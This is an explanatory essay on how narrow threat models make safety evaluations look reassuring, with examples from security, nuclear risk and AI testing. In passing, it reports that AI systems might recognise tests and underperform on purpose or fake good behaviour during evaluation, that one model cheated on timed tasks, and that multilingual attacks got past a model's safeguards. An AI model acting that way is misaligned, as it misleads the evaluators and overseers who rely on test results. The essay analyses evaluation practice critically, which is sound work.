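# Threat model gerrymandering: how choosing narrow threat models can make safety evaluations look more reassuring

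## What is a threat model, and what does it mean to gerrymander one?

A threat model is a statement of who or what could cause harm, by what means, with what knowledge and access, and to what end, which evaluators then judge a system against. Software companies write threat models for their products, regulators write them for nuclear plants, and AI developers write them before testing whether a new model could help someone break into a network or build a weapon. Gerrymandering a threat model means drawing it to leave out risks that there is reason to think are serious, while people present or interpret the evaluation's result as if it covered those risks.

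Nobody can test for everything, so every threat model leaves something out. This is usually harmless, but not when the missing part is important and the people relying on the result don't know it is missing. The testers may then have done competent work and still given false comfort. Van Oorschot (2021) writes in *Computer Security and the Internet*, a standard textbook, that a mismatch between the threat model and reality can produce "a dangerously false sense of security".

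### What goes into a threat model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper is about adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as subtly altered images, that someone has designed to make a machine learning system err.

The goals settle what counts as a successful attack. The maker of a malware detector minds very much if a malicious program gets through, and may not mind at all if an attacker can make a harmless program set off the alarm. Knowledge runs from full sight of the system's inner workings (white-box access) down to the bare ability to send queries and read the answers (black-box access). Capabilities are what the attacker may actually do. For image classifiers the usual rule permits only small changes: the attacker may replace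 an image x with another image x′ as long as the distance between them, D(x, x′), stays within a budget ε. A common measure of robustness is then

E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum taken over every x′ for which D(x, x′) < ε.

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label, L measures how wrong the answer is, and E is an average over ordinary images. The formula gives the average damage when the attacker makes the most damaging change the budget allows to each image. The threat model appears in the formula as the condition on the maximum, so choosing a different distance measure or a different ε changes what is being measured.

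Carlini and colleagues also want evaluators to assume an adaptive attacker, one who changes method in response to the defence. Some defences scramble the gradients, the slope information that standard attacks follow towards an error. Standard attacks then fail and the defence looks strong, but an attacker who knows about the scrambling can recover the gradients by querying the model and get past the defence. Gutmann's *Some Thoughts on Threat Modelling* gives an older example. The Belgian fortress designer Henri Brialmont assumed that no army could move artillery of more than 210 mm calibre over land, because no road or bridge of the time could bear the weight. The German military asked the arms maker Krupp for a 420 mm gun that could be taken apart into five pieces, each lighter than an ordinary 210 mm gun, and used it to destroy the forts at Liège.

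Harm does not need an adversary, however. Van Oorschot defines a threat as any combination of circumstances and entities that might harm assets, which includes a lava flow, and his list of people to consider includes employees who mean no harm and know little about security. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) separate human misuse of AI from harm by an AI system that acts on its own in ways its developers did not intend. In the second case, the evaluator has to ask about the system what Carlini and colleagues ask about the attacker: what it is disposed to do, what it can do, and whether it can tell a test from real use. Barnett and Thiergart think that nobody can yet measure the dispositions, and they warn that a system might recognise a test and underperform on purpose. The difficulty of testing this part of a threat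 model does not make it safe to omit.

A pathway is one route from a cause of any kind to a harm, such as from a thief, through an unlocked back door, to a missing television. An exclusion is a pathway that the threat model leaves out, either explicitly or by not mentioning it.

### From the threat model to the safety claim

Van Oorschot uses a small electronic safe in a hotel room to show how much the choice of threat model matters. The guest chooses a combination, and after three wrong tries the safe locks until someone from maintenance resets it.

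Suppose the manager wants to know whether the safe is good enough. Her threat model is a thief who gets into the room, does not know the combination and has to guess. That determines what she tests, which is how often such a thief would open the safe within three tries. If the code has four digits and the guest chose it at random, the answer is 3 times in 10,000. She also needs a threshold, a level at which she would start to worry, and settles on 1 in 1,000. The safe passes, so she puts a card on the desk telling guests that their valuables are secure. The card states her safety claim, the conclusion that someone draws from an evaluation.

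The manager's test is sound, but it shows only that a stranger who must guess the combination will nearly always fail, and the card leaves out that condition. Guests forget their combinations, so somebody on the staff must have a master code, and a dishonest employee with that code does not have to guess. Such an employee is an insider, a person who could use their legitimate access to cause harm.

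All safety claims have a condition of this kind, even if nobody writes it down. Van Oorschot points out that a security model can guarantee protection against every attack it covers while the actual system remains open to other attacks. Carlini and colleagues argue that a security claim without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. If "secure" means secure against anyone doing anything, the claim is false, because an unconstrained attacker could alter the numbers inside the network. If nobody has defined "secure", the defender can always reply that a successful attack was not the kind intended.

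AI evaluations also move from threat model to claim, but with more steps at which the scope can shrink. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) set out the steps: identify the decision the evaluation will inform, choose the threat models and concrete risk scenarios, work out which capabilities are essential to an attacker, and set the level at which each capability becomes dangerous. In their worked example, an official must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system that might help software developers without security training attack critical infrastructure. They assume that she cares only about the coming year, her own jurisdiction, and developers who already work at the infrastructure in question.

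That last assumption changes what the test measures. An insider knows the target and starts from within its network, so skill at scouting the target from outside is no longer a critical capability. Lateral movement, the skill of getting from one machine on a network to more important ones, still is. The threshold therefore concerns malicious code that moves through the network undetected when someone runs it from the inside. An AI system could pass if it was superb at finding an outsider a way in but mediocre after that. Gekker and colleagues state each assumption plainly, as an illustration of good method. The danger comes if the official later announces that the system "does not help people attack critical infrastructure", because that claim leaves out the restriction to insiders.

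### Why "gerrymander"?

The word "gerrymandering" comes from elections, where *Pack-Crack-Pack* (Bouton, Genicot and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the manipulation of electoral maps by political parties. Suppose fifty voters, thirty for party A and twenty for party B, are divided into five districts of ten. If B draws the map, it can pack eighteen of A's voters into two districts, nine in each, and spread the other twelve over the remaining three, four in each. B then wins three districts by six votes to four, which gives it a majority of the seats with 40 per cent of the vote. Every ballot is genuine and correctly counted, but B has its majority because of where the district lines were drawn.

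A threat model also draws a line, in this case around pathways to harm, and honest testing inside that line can give an answer that a different line would reverse. The comparison is imperfect because a mapmaker has to put every voter in some district, whereas an excluded pathway isn't counted at all. Removing voters from the roll may be a closer parallel. Exclusions from a threat model can also go unstated, which makes them harder to spot than the boundaries on a public district map.

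"Threat model gerrymandering" is best taken as a descriptive label, since it does not appear to be an established term with a founding paper, but the complaint is old. Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, mocks software designers for circular reasoning: "Our threat model is whatever our application defends against." In *WYTM?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Grigg (2003) called the threat model the starting point for everything in the field and complained that he and his colleagues could not work out what threat models several current products had. Bicking, in *Threat Model*, quotes an article, apparently also by Grigg, about the standard assumption that the computers at each end of a connection are secure and only the line between them is hostile. The article praises the assumption as clean and simple, and adds drily that "we just happen to have a solution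 for it".

### A working definition

Threat model gerrymandering has taken place when all of the following hold:

1. The threat model leaves out a pathway.
2. At the time, there was reason to think that pathway serious.
3. Someone states the conclusion, or an audience receives it, more broadly than the scope allows.

The second condition refers to time so that evaluators are not judged in hindsight. An attack that nobody could have foreseen does not count against them, and neither does a trivial one. Van Oorschot notes that nearly any building is vulnerable to lava, but the risk is nil if there is no volcano nearby. The hotel's master code does count, because the manager issued it and so knew that it existed.

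The third condition covers readers as well as authors because an evaluation exists to inform a decision, and the decision goes just as wrong whoever leaves out the scope. Some will find this harsh, since an evaluator may describe the scope carefully in an appendix and a newspaper may still omit it. How far to hold the evaluator responsible is a separate question, which depends a good deal on whether she could have foreseen the misreading and did anything to prevent it.

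The definition leaves out intent for much the same reason. The guest who loses his money is no better off if the manager merely forgot about the master code. Intent is also hard to establish from outside, partly because people come to believe their own rationalizations. *Rationalizing threat models*, a blog post by a security practitioner, gives the corporate firewall as an example. For about 25 years, companies treated traffic from inside their own networks as benign and traffic from outside as suspect. They did this because internal machines were full of holes that administrators dared not patch, for fear of breaking something, and the gateway to the internet was the one place where a filter would work. The post complains that the available defence ended up determining the threat model, so that people came to believe the inside was safe when in fact they had no way to protect it.

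The same post describes a browser maker that defended storing users' passwords unencrypted by arguing that an attacker who controls the computer can capture them anyway. That is true, but getting to read somebody's files is much easier than getting and keeping control of the machine, so the company was using a hard attack to excuse ignoring an easy one. The author, who is writing from memory and doesn't name the company, assumes it was sincere and thinks it had a respectable but unstated reason, which was that a master password would have put users off.

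A bad exclusion need not come from a bad motive, but the motive matters a great deal for blame. An evaluator who omits a pathway to get a passing result has deceived the people relying on that result. One who believed their own excuse for the omission has been careless, and one who was short of time may have been neither deceptive nor careless. The motive also matters for the remedy, since a reminder will help an evaluator who forgot a pathway but won't stop one who left it out deliberately.

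### What it is not

Misreporting is the easiest practice to distinguish from gerrymandering. If the hotel's tester opens the safe forty times in a thousand attempts and writes down "none", anyone who repeats the test will find that the record is false. Repeating a gerrymandered test can give the same result every time, because each repetition uses the same threat model.

Poor testing within the stated scope is also a separate fault from gerrymandering. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw in software. Researchers at Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions around it, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. The threat model had included this pathway from the start,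 so the remedy was more thorough testing, with no change of scope.

In practice the two faults can be hard to separate. Suppose a defence passes because the testers used only off-the-shelf attacks. This is weak testing if the stated threat model includes attackers who know about the defence, but an exclusion if the threat model assumes an attacker who has never heard of it. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Carlini and a co-author from outside the group did so in an earlier paper, but only to show that certain defences failed even against such a weak attacker. They now regret not making this clear, and ask others not to cite the paper in support of the assumption.

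A coverage gap is the difference between the pathways an evaluation examines and those that exist where people use the system. It can arise without bias. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses a similar term more narrowly, for the difference between the population a threat model is written for and the population that ends up with the system. Gaikwad gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, 75 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, in English and in machine translation into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 in 375 attempts (9.3 per cent) across the other languages.

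This evidence is weak. Another AI model did the grading, no native speaker checked it, and the 375 attempts repeat the same 75 requests five times, so the statistical test in the paper probably overstates the certainty. But it is enough to show how such a gap can arise when people write tests in the language they work in. Gaikwad also cites an experiment from late 2023 in which researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 per cent of the time with a multilingual attack. The risk has been known for years, which makes it harder to excuse an evaluator who tests only in English today and calls a model safe for users everywhere.

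Openly stating which threats are in scope is ordinary good practice. Van Oorschot wants designers to record explicitly which threats are out of scope. Carlini and colleagues say that when researchers claim only that a defence withstands changes up to a certain size on a certain measure, an attack outside those limits may be valuable research, but it does not break the defence. *The Internet Threat Model*, a section of a book on the protocols that encrypt web traffic, warns that designers who never decide which threats to stop worrying about reach deadlock.

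Openness protects only those who see the statement, though. The engineers who wrote the internet's security guidelines plainly stated their assumption that the computers at either end of an exchange had not been compromised. In *Do we need an expanded Internet threat model?*, Trammel, Arkko and colleagues later asked whether that assumption was still good enough. Gutmann is blunter. He thinks that eavesdropping on card payments, which the encryption was meant to prevent, hardly ever happened, and that users' real difficulty was knowing who was at the other end. The result, in his view, was a worldwide phishing industry. Shoppers who took an encrypted connection to mean a safe purchase had not read the guidelines. Whether the engineers gerrymandered their threat model depends on how early they had reason to expect phishing.

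## How does leaving out a threat change the result?

An exclusion can make a safety claim slightly wrong or wrong by a factor of thirty, and fairly simple arithmetic is enough to tell which. Suppose a hospital wants to know how likely it is that someone will steal its patient records in the coming year. It could happen in five ways, with these risks (all the numbers are invented):

| Pathway | Yearly risk | Tested? |
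|---|---|---|
| Outsiders exploit unpatched software | 0.2% | Yes |
| Outsiders guess a password | 0.1% | Yes |
| Outsiders intercept records in transit | 0.1% | Yes |
| An employee sells the records | 1.0% | No |
| Thieves come in through a supplier's connection | 0.6% | No |

### Omission

The hospital hires a security firm whose threat model covers only outsiders attacking the hospital's own systems over the internet. The firm examines software, passwords and interception, and reports a yearly risk of 0.4 per cent. Its testing is perfect, so the figure is right for those three pathways, but the risk from all five pathways is about 2.0 per cent, five times as high.

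Suppose the hospital spends its security budget on what the firm tested, and halves all three risks. The reported figure falls from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent, and the director tells the board that the risk of theft has halved. But the total risk has fallen only from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent, or by a tenth. In general, if the threat model covers a share s of the total risk, and the hospital cuts the covered part by a fraction c, the total falls by a fraction s × c, which here is 0.2 × 0.5. If the hospital had instead spent the same money on supervising employees and halved that risk, the total would have fallen by a quarter, but the reported figure would not have changed. Judging security staff by the reported figure therefore gives them an incentive to work on the tested risks, even when supervising employees would reduce the total risk more.

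Adding up the risks only approximates the total, because the sum counts a year with two thefts twice. If the five pathways are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.998 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.990 × 0.994), or 1.99 per cent. The error is small for rare events, but five independent pathways at 40 per cent each would add up to 200 per cent, when the true chance is 92 per cent. If instead thefts of every kind happen in the same years, the chance of at least one could be as low as 1.0 per cent, the risk from employees alone. The total can also exceed the sum, because thieves may combine a supplier's connection with a guessed password when neither would have got them in alone, and the table doesn't include such combinations.

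Experts have made this mistake when the stakes were high. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on estimating the chance of very unlikely disasters, describes the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

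Error bars don't account for threats that were left out. The hospital's security firm might honestly report 0.4 per cent, give or take 0.1, when the true figure is 2.0, because the error bars cover only what the firm looked at. In its guidance on calculating accident risks, the US nuclear regulator (NRC) treats completeness as a separate kind of uncertainty, alongside uncertainty about a model's numbers and about the model itself. An earlier NRC draft gives two examples of what can be missing: phenomena that nobody has recognised, and factors that people know about but have no agreed method of analysing. Only omitting the second kind could be gerrymandering, because somebody had reason to think of those factors.

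An argument that an AI system is safe also needs some reason to believe that the threats it leaves out add little risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through such an argument for an imaginary AI assistant. A safety case is a structured argument in which broad claims rest on smaller ones. Most of this one concerns a single pathway, in which people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 misuse the assistant. A red team, whose job is to get past the safeguards, tries to obtain harmful answers, and the developer uses the time this takes to estimate risk.

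But the argument also depends on the claim that the assistant cannot cause the relevant kind of harm in any other way. The red team's work doesn't support that claim, because it covers only the chosen pathway. Clymer and colleagues state the claim explicitly near the top of the argument, where critics can challenge it. A developer who copied the testing but dropped the claim would be in the same position as the hospital.

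Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can think of every way advanced AI could cause harm. They suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that people miss. Leaving out a threat that nobody had reason to expect is an innocent coverage gap, but the threat still adds to the total risk.

### Displacement

The 1.8 per cent figure assumes that thieves who can no longer get in over the internet give up, but some may bribe an employee instead. If half of the blocked thieves switch to an excluded pathway and succeed as often as they used to over the internet, half of the reduction in risk is lost and the total is 1.9 per cent. The firm's next report will still put the risk at 0.2 per cent, because thefts by employees are outside its scope.

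The net gain is g × (1 − m × r), where g is the gain on the tested pathways, m is the share of blocked attackers who move, and r is their success rate on the new pathway relative to the old one. An unguarded pathway may well be easier. If thieves succeed twice as often on the new pathway, the improvement is canceled when half of the blocked thieves move, and the hospital is worse off than when it started if more than half do.

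The best-known example comes from terrorism. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly figures on transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges but, in the long run, also increased assassinations. A University of Alabama news item about Enders's work, *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, reports that an earlier study by William Landes had found far fewer hijackings in the three years after American airports installed the detectors in 1973. Enders found that other complex attacks had replaced the prevented hijackings one for one. If that is right, Landes's count of hijackings was correct but would have badly misled anyone who used it to measure terrorism as a whole.

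Later work is more encouraging. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, re-examined the metal detectors using groups that had attacked aviation before. They found a mixture of displacement and its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls where nobody has added protection. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of ordinary crime prevention and concluded that displacement is the exception, and that when it happens it is on average smaller than the gain from prevention. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, those evaluations checked for displacement or diffusion 572 times, and found displacement in 26 per cent of the checks and diffusion in 27 per cent.

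Those totals look more reassuring than the results most relevant to threat models. A threat model usually leaves out methods, targets or kinds of attacker, but nearly half of the checks looked for crime moving from place to place, and those checks accounted for most of the diffusion. In the same data, the 300 checks on other types of movement (to another offence, target, tactic or time) found displacement in 28 per cent of cases and diffusion in 17 per cent.

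Displacement also depends on the offender's motivation. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that career criminals are more likely than opportunists to carry on after someone blocks their usual crime, and that offenders prefer methods and places they already know. Losing half the gain is therefore plausible with a determined thief who already knows somebody on the staff, but probably too pessimistic with a casual one. With enough diffusion, the hospital's total risk might fall by more than a tenth. Accidents such as floods are not displaced at all, because nobody is choosing how to cause them.

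The evidence may still understate displacement. The Center also points out that offenders sometimes move to crimes that are harder to detect, or to areas where researchers have no data. A narrow threat model hides displacement in the same way, because an evaluator who has excluded a pathway has no reason to count the attackers who switch to it.

### Hidden conditions

A pathway may be inside the threat model and still get too low a figure, if the figure holds only under assumptions that nobody mentions. Ord and colleagues give the formula, in which A means that the assumptions behind the estimate are sound:

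P(harm) = P(harm given A) × P(A) + P(harm given not A) × P(not A)

An evaluator normally reports only P(harm given A). Suppose an AI developer reports a 0.1 per cent chance that its model will cause serious harm in a year, on the assumption that the model behaves in use as it did in testing. Suppose also that this assumption has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and that if it is false the chance of harm is 10 per cent. (These figures are invented too.) The sum is then

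0.1% × 0.9 + 10% × 0.1 = 0.09% + 1.0% = 1.09%,

which is about eleven times the reported figure. More than nine-tenths of the risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is wrong. Clymer and colleagues list this very assumption in their safety case, with the example that the model must not be faking good behaviour during the evaluation.

The gap widens as the reported risk gets smaller. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the true probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported one. The same chance of a flaw would hardly change a reported risk of 10 per cent. One in a thousand is, if anything, too low for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that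 journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

They also describe a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. It put the chance that the collider would produce a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the reported risk. After the accelerator had been running for five years, two other researchers noticed a gap in the analysis. It had used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction. The repaired estimate was even lower than the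 original, so the conclusion held, but until then people had been relying on a flawed argument.

Correcting an unnoticed flaw could as easily lower a risk estimate of 50 per cent as raise it, but nearly any correction to an estimate of one in a billion will raise it, because there is almost no room below it. The formula's weakness is that P(harm given not A) is usually a guess, though an auditor who can't estimate it can still ask how large it would have to be to change the decision.

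P(A) also falls quickly as assumptions accumulate. The safety case of Clymer and colleagues rests on eleven claims that its outline doesn't break down further. If each had a 95 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be 0.95¹¹, or about 57 per cent. Real claims are not independent, since a careless developer will tend to get several wrong at once. This raises the chance that all eleven are true, but it also means that if one is false, others probably are too.

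### Thresholds joined by "and"

Many AI developers set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies call for stronger safeguards. The wording of a threshold can narrow a threat model without anyone removing a pathway from a list. For example, a threshold might require that a model help a novice, cover every stage of an attack, need no expert to correct its mistakes, and give more help than a search engine. If each condition is true of half the models the developer tests, independently of the others, about 6 per cent of the models (0.5⁴) meet all four conditions, while about 94 per cent meet at least one.

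The developer could also have required any two of the four, which 69 per cent of the models would meet, or any three, which 31 per cent would meet. The tests and their results would be the same in each case. Developers revise their thresholds from time to time, and requiring a fifth condition of the same kind would reduce the share of models that meet all of them from 6 per cent to 3.

Sometimes a threat model should require several conditions at once. If an attack has four stages and the attacker can do none of them alone, an AI model that helps with only three is no use to him. But another attacker may be able to do the remaining stage himself or have a friend who can. Each added condition therefore excludes some people. Requiring that the model "helps a novice" leaves out the half-trained chemist, and requiring that it "covers every stage" leaves out anyone who needed help with only one.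 Whether the excluded people matter is an empirical question.

Assuming that the conditions are independent exaggerates this contrast. A more capable model is more likely to meet each condition, so the conditions will tend to be true or false together. If they always were, half the models would meet all four and half would meet none, and the choice between "and" and "or" would make no difference. Real thresholds presumably fall between that case and full independence.

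### Choosing among estimates

An evaluator can also leave out estimates. Suppose five teams independently estimate the same risk by equally defensible methods, each as likely to be too high as too low, and the developer publishes only the lowest figure. That figure is too high only if all five are, which happens one time in 32. It is therefore too low about 97 per cent of the time, even though no team was biased.

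The size of the error depends on how much the estimates scatter. Suppose the errors are independent and lognormal, meaning that they follow a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the figure instead of adding to it, and that one standard deviation is a factor of three. Each estimate is then

estimate = true risk × 3^z,

where z is a random draw from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest estimate is the one with the lowest z, so all that remains is to find the average lowest value among five draws. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces a table by Smith and Winkler, two decision analysts who studied people who pick the option with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed. The highest of five draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. By symmetry the lowest is 1.16 below it, and the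 published figure is typically

true risk × 3^(−1.16) = true risk ÷ 3.6.

If the developer publishes the lowest of two estimates, the figure is typically 1.9 times too low, and with ten estimates it is 5.4 times too low. If an opponent published the highest of the same five estimates, that figure would be 3.6 times too high, so the two could disagree by a factor of 13 while both quoted sound work. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about expectation bias, the tendency to reach the answer one wants. They expect it to push advocates of a project towards concluding that the project is safe, and protesters towards concluding that it is dangerous.

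Estimates that share data or methods have correlated errors, so choosing among them biases the result less. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ on a log scale, the 1.16 is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of one half, the published figure is about 2.5 times too low instead of 3.6, and at a correlation of one, the choice of estimate makes no difference. Any error common to all five estimates remains in the published figure, whichever one is chosen.

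METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, faced a choice of this kind when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The time horizon is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. The model sometimes cheated. When METR counted cheating as failure, its standard method, the estimate was 11.3 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR published all three estimates and said it considered none of them robust.

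Anyone who wanted the model to look less capable could have quoted only the 11.3-hour figure and truthfully called it the standard result. The three figures come from scoring the same runs in different ways, so the formula for five teams does not apply, but the highest is more than twenty times the lowest.

Publishing only the lowest of several estimates also compounds the other effects. Suppose the hospital has halved its tested risks to 0.2 per cent, and half of the blocked thieves have turned to its employees instead. If it then commissions five estimates of the tested risk, with the same scatter as before, and publishes the lowest, the published figure will typically be about 0.06 per cent. The true total risk is 1.9 per cent, more than thirty times as high.

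### Why more testing does not help

The natural response to an unconvincing test is to run a bigger one. Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons of the "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Under this rule, if no complication has occurred in n patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent cases without a complication is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact limit in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which is very close to 3/n when n is large. For 3,000 trials without a complication, both formulas give about 0.1 per cent.

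Suppose the hospital fixes every fault the security firm found, and the firm can then simulate a whole year of outside attacks as often as it likes. It never sees a theft. Leaving displacement aside, the excluded risks stay where they were:

| Simulated years without a theft | Upper limit on tested risk | Excluded risk | Total could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
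| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.6% | 1.61% |

Increasing the number of simulations from 300 to 3,000 is worthwhile. The next 27,000 lower the limit on the total by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and a million more could not bring it below 1.6%. Yet the board will find "no thefts in 30,000 simulated years" far more reassuring than "no thefts in 300".

More testing likewise does not address a hidden condition unless the tests target that condition. In the AI developer's case, unlimited testing might reduce P(harm given A) to zero, but 1.0 per cent would remain. Selection is a partial exception. More trials will bring the five estimates together, leaving less room to choose, if they differ because each team ran too few. If the teams disagree about method, as with METR's three scoring rules, more trials will make each estimate more precise but will not bring them closer together.

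The rule of three also requires the trials to be independent, and in AI testing they often aren't. A developer may write 100 harmful requests and rephrase each one 30 times to reach 3,000. If the model treats all the rephrasings of a request alike, the developer has effectively run only 100 trials, and the limit is 3 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. A drug trial that never tests patients' livers will find no liver damage, however many patients it enrols. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

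## Which parts of a threat model can be narrowed, and what has been missed that way?

An evaluator can narrow at least seven parts of a threat model. The table lists them for an imaginary test of whether a chatbot helps people commit fraud.

| Part of the threat model | A wide choice | A narrower choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Anyone, including bank staff | Strangers with no experience of fraud |
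| What counts as harm | Any loss to a victim | Losses above $10,000 |
| Access and means | The chatbot plus any other tool | The chatbot's public website alone |
| Effort and time | Months of attempts | One afternoon |
| Languages and populations | Everyone who can reach the chatbot | English speakers |
| Stage of the system's life | First use inside the company until withdrawal | The version on release day |
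| Baseline for comparison | What fraudsters could do without AI | What they could do with last year's chatbot |

An evaluator short of time could plausibly make any of the narrower choices, but together they can leave very little of the fraud in the test. If each of the first six kept half of the fraud, independently of the others, the test would cover 1/64 of it, or about 1.6 per cent. The baseline changes what the evaluator subtracts from her result, not which frauds she counts.

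There is evidence of bias if something suggests that people excluded a pathway because of how that would affect the evaluation's result. The exclusion is a blind spot if they never thought of the pathway, or copied their threat model from people who hadn't. Some exclusions are neither, because someone considered the pathway and openly left it out for a reason that may or may not be good.

### Who attacks

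*Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson's 1993 paper, describes a consensus in the early cash machine industry that criminals would have the skills of a government signals agency. Equipment makers therefore concentrated on encryption strong enough to keep such people from working out customers' PINs. Anderson found that most thieves had actually exploited badly installed equipment and poor management. Only two of the technical attacks that worried the industry most had caused losses, and he thought both could just as easily count as failures of implementation.

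Many of the thieves had inside help or were insiders themselves. Banks in the English-speaking world dismissed about one per cent of their staff each year for disciplinary reasons, often petty theft. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 employees that issued cards and PINs through its branches might expect staff to steal a card and PIN about twice every business day. That is roughly 500 thefts a year, and a test of the encryption would reveal none of them, because the thief types in the correct PIN. An AI developer who leaves insiders out of a security standard takes a similar risk.

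The English banks also misread their evidence. They argued that a fault in their computers would produce disputed withdrawals all over the country. Most disputed withdrawals took place near the customer's home or workplace, so the banks blamed careless customers. But a dishonest clerk at the local branch would also use a machine nearby, so each such theft made the banks more confident in their system.

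Anderson's "most frauds" is an informed judgment by someone working for one side, not a count from a representative sample. He was an expert for hundreds of customers who were suing the banks, and he drew on interviews with former bank employees and criminals, statements by victims and the literature. His judgment has some independent support. Anderson reports that a senior scientist from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, heard his findings and confirmed that the military had had similar experiences.

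For the designers, this looks like a blind spot. They had imported their expertise from the military, and they had no public inquiries, like those that follow air crashes, from which to learn how their products failed. The British banks' omission is harder to explain that way, because they had a financial reason not to look closely at their own staff. American rules made a bank refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could prove that the customer was cheating, whereas British banks could tell customers that they were lying or mistaken. In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million daily transactions, or one in 1.5 million. Under pressure from the lawsuit, that figure rose in stages to one in 34,000, which is 44 times as many. This doesn't prove that any bank ignored insiders deliberately.

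### What counts as harm

Suppose a man installs cameras and a smart lock in the flat he shares with his girlfriend, and uses them to watch her and control when she goes out. An evaluator who counts only unauthorised access as harm will find none, because the man owns the account, every command he sends is authorised, and the devices work as designed.

*Safe at Home* (Slupska, 2019) reviewed forty papers on smart home security and found violence by intimate partners "almost entirely absent" from their threat models. A tally of threats in Slupska's 2021 slides, *Security Through Care*, apparently comes from the same review. It lists eavesdropping 14 times, replay attacks (recording a valid signal and sending it again) 10 times, and insider attacks three times.

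A count of papers shows what researchers wrote about, not how often abuse happens. Some omissions are also reasonable, since a paper about how a lock encrypts its radio signal doesn't need to discuss abusive partners. But if almost none of forty papers considers these partners, someone who reads the whole literature to find out whether smart homes are safe will learn almost nothing about them, even though they are among the people most likely to have the password.

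Slupska argues that the omission is systematic. She connects it with an old habit of treating violence in the home as a private matter, which keeps it off the list of security problems. If she is right, the whole field shares this blind spot. She does not suggest that researchers left out abusive partners to make the devices look safe. But she does say that the field risks "dismissing" such abuse as well as omitting it, and dismissing it would mean that researchers had considered it.

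### Access and means

Companies often run sensitive work on computers that belong to somebody else. Intel and AMD sell processors that encrypt such work in memory, inside a "trusted execution environment" or "secure enclave". Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), a blog post from a firm that sells testing equipment, describes this technology as promising protection even against a malicious administrator, but points out that its threat models have always excluded physical attacks. That exclusion matters because an administrator may well have physical access to the machine, or know somebody who does.

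In 2025, two academic teams broke the protection with excluded attacks, using hardware that Keysight prices at $50 to $1,000. In October, one of the teams extended its work to newer machines with an attack called TEE.fail. According to a post by the security writer Schneier, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail defeats the latest protections from all three chipmakers. The attack takes about three minutes, but the attacker must also have taken control of the core of the operating system.

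Intel and AMD did not dispute that the attacks work. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, states that the research does not change the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix, and it did so again for another physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. If an evaluator accepts this scope, such attacks add nothing to the measured risk, however cheap they become. The same happens when a nuclear regulator leaves a weapon off the list of what attackers are assumed to carry.

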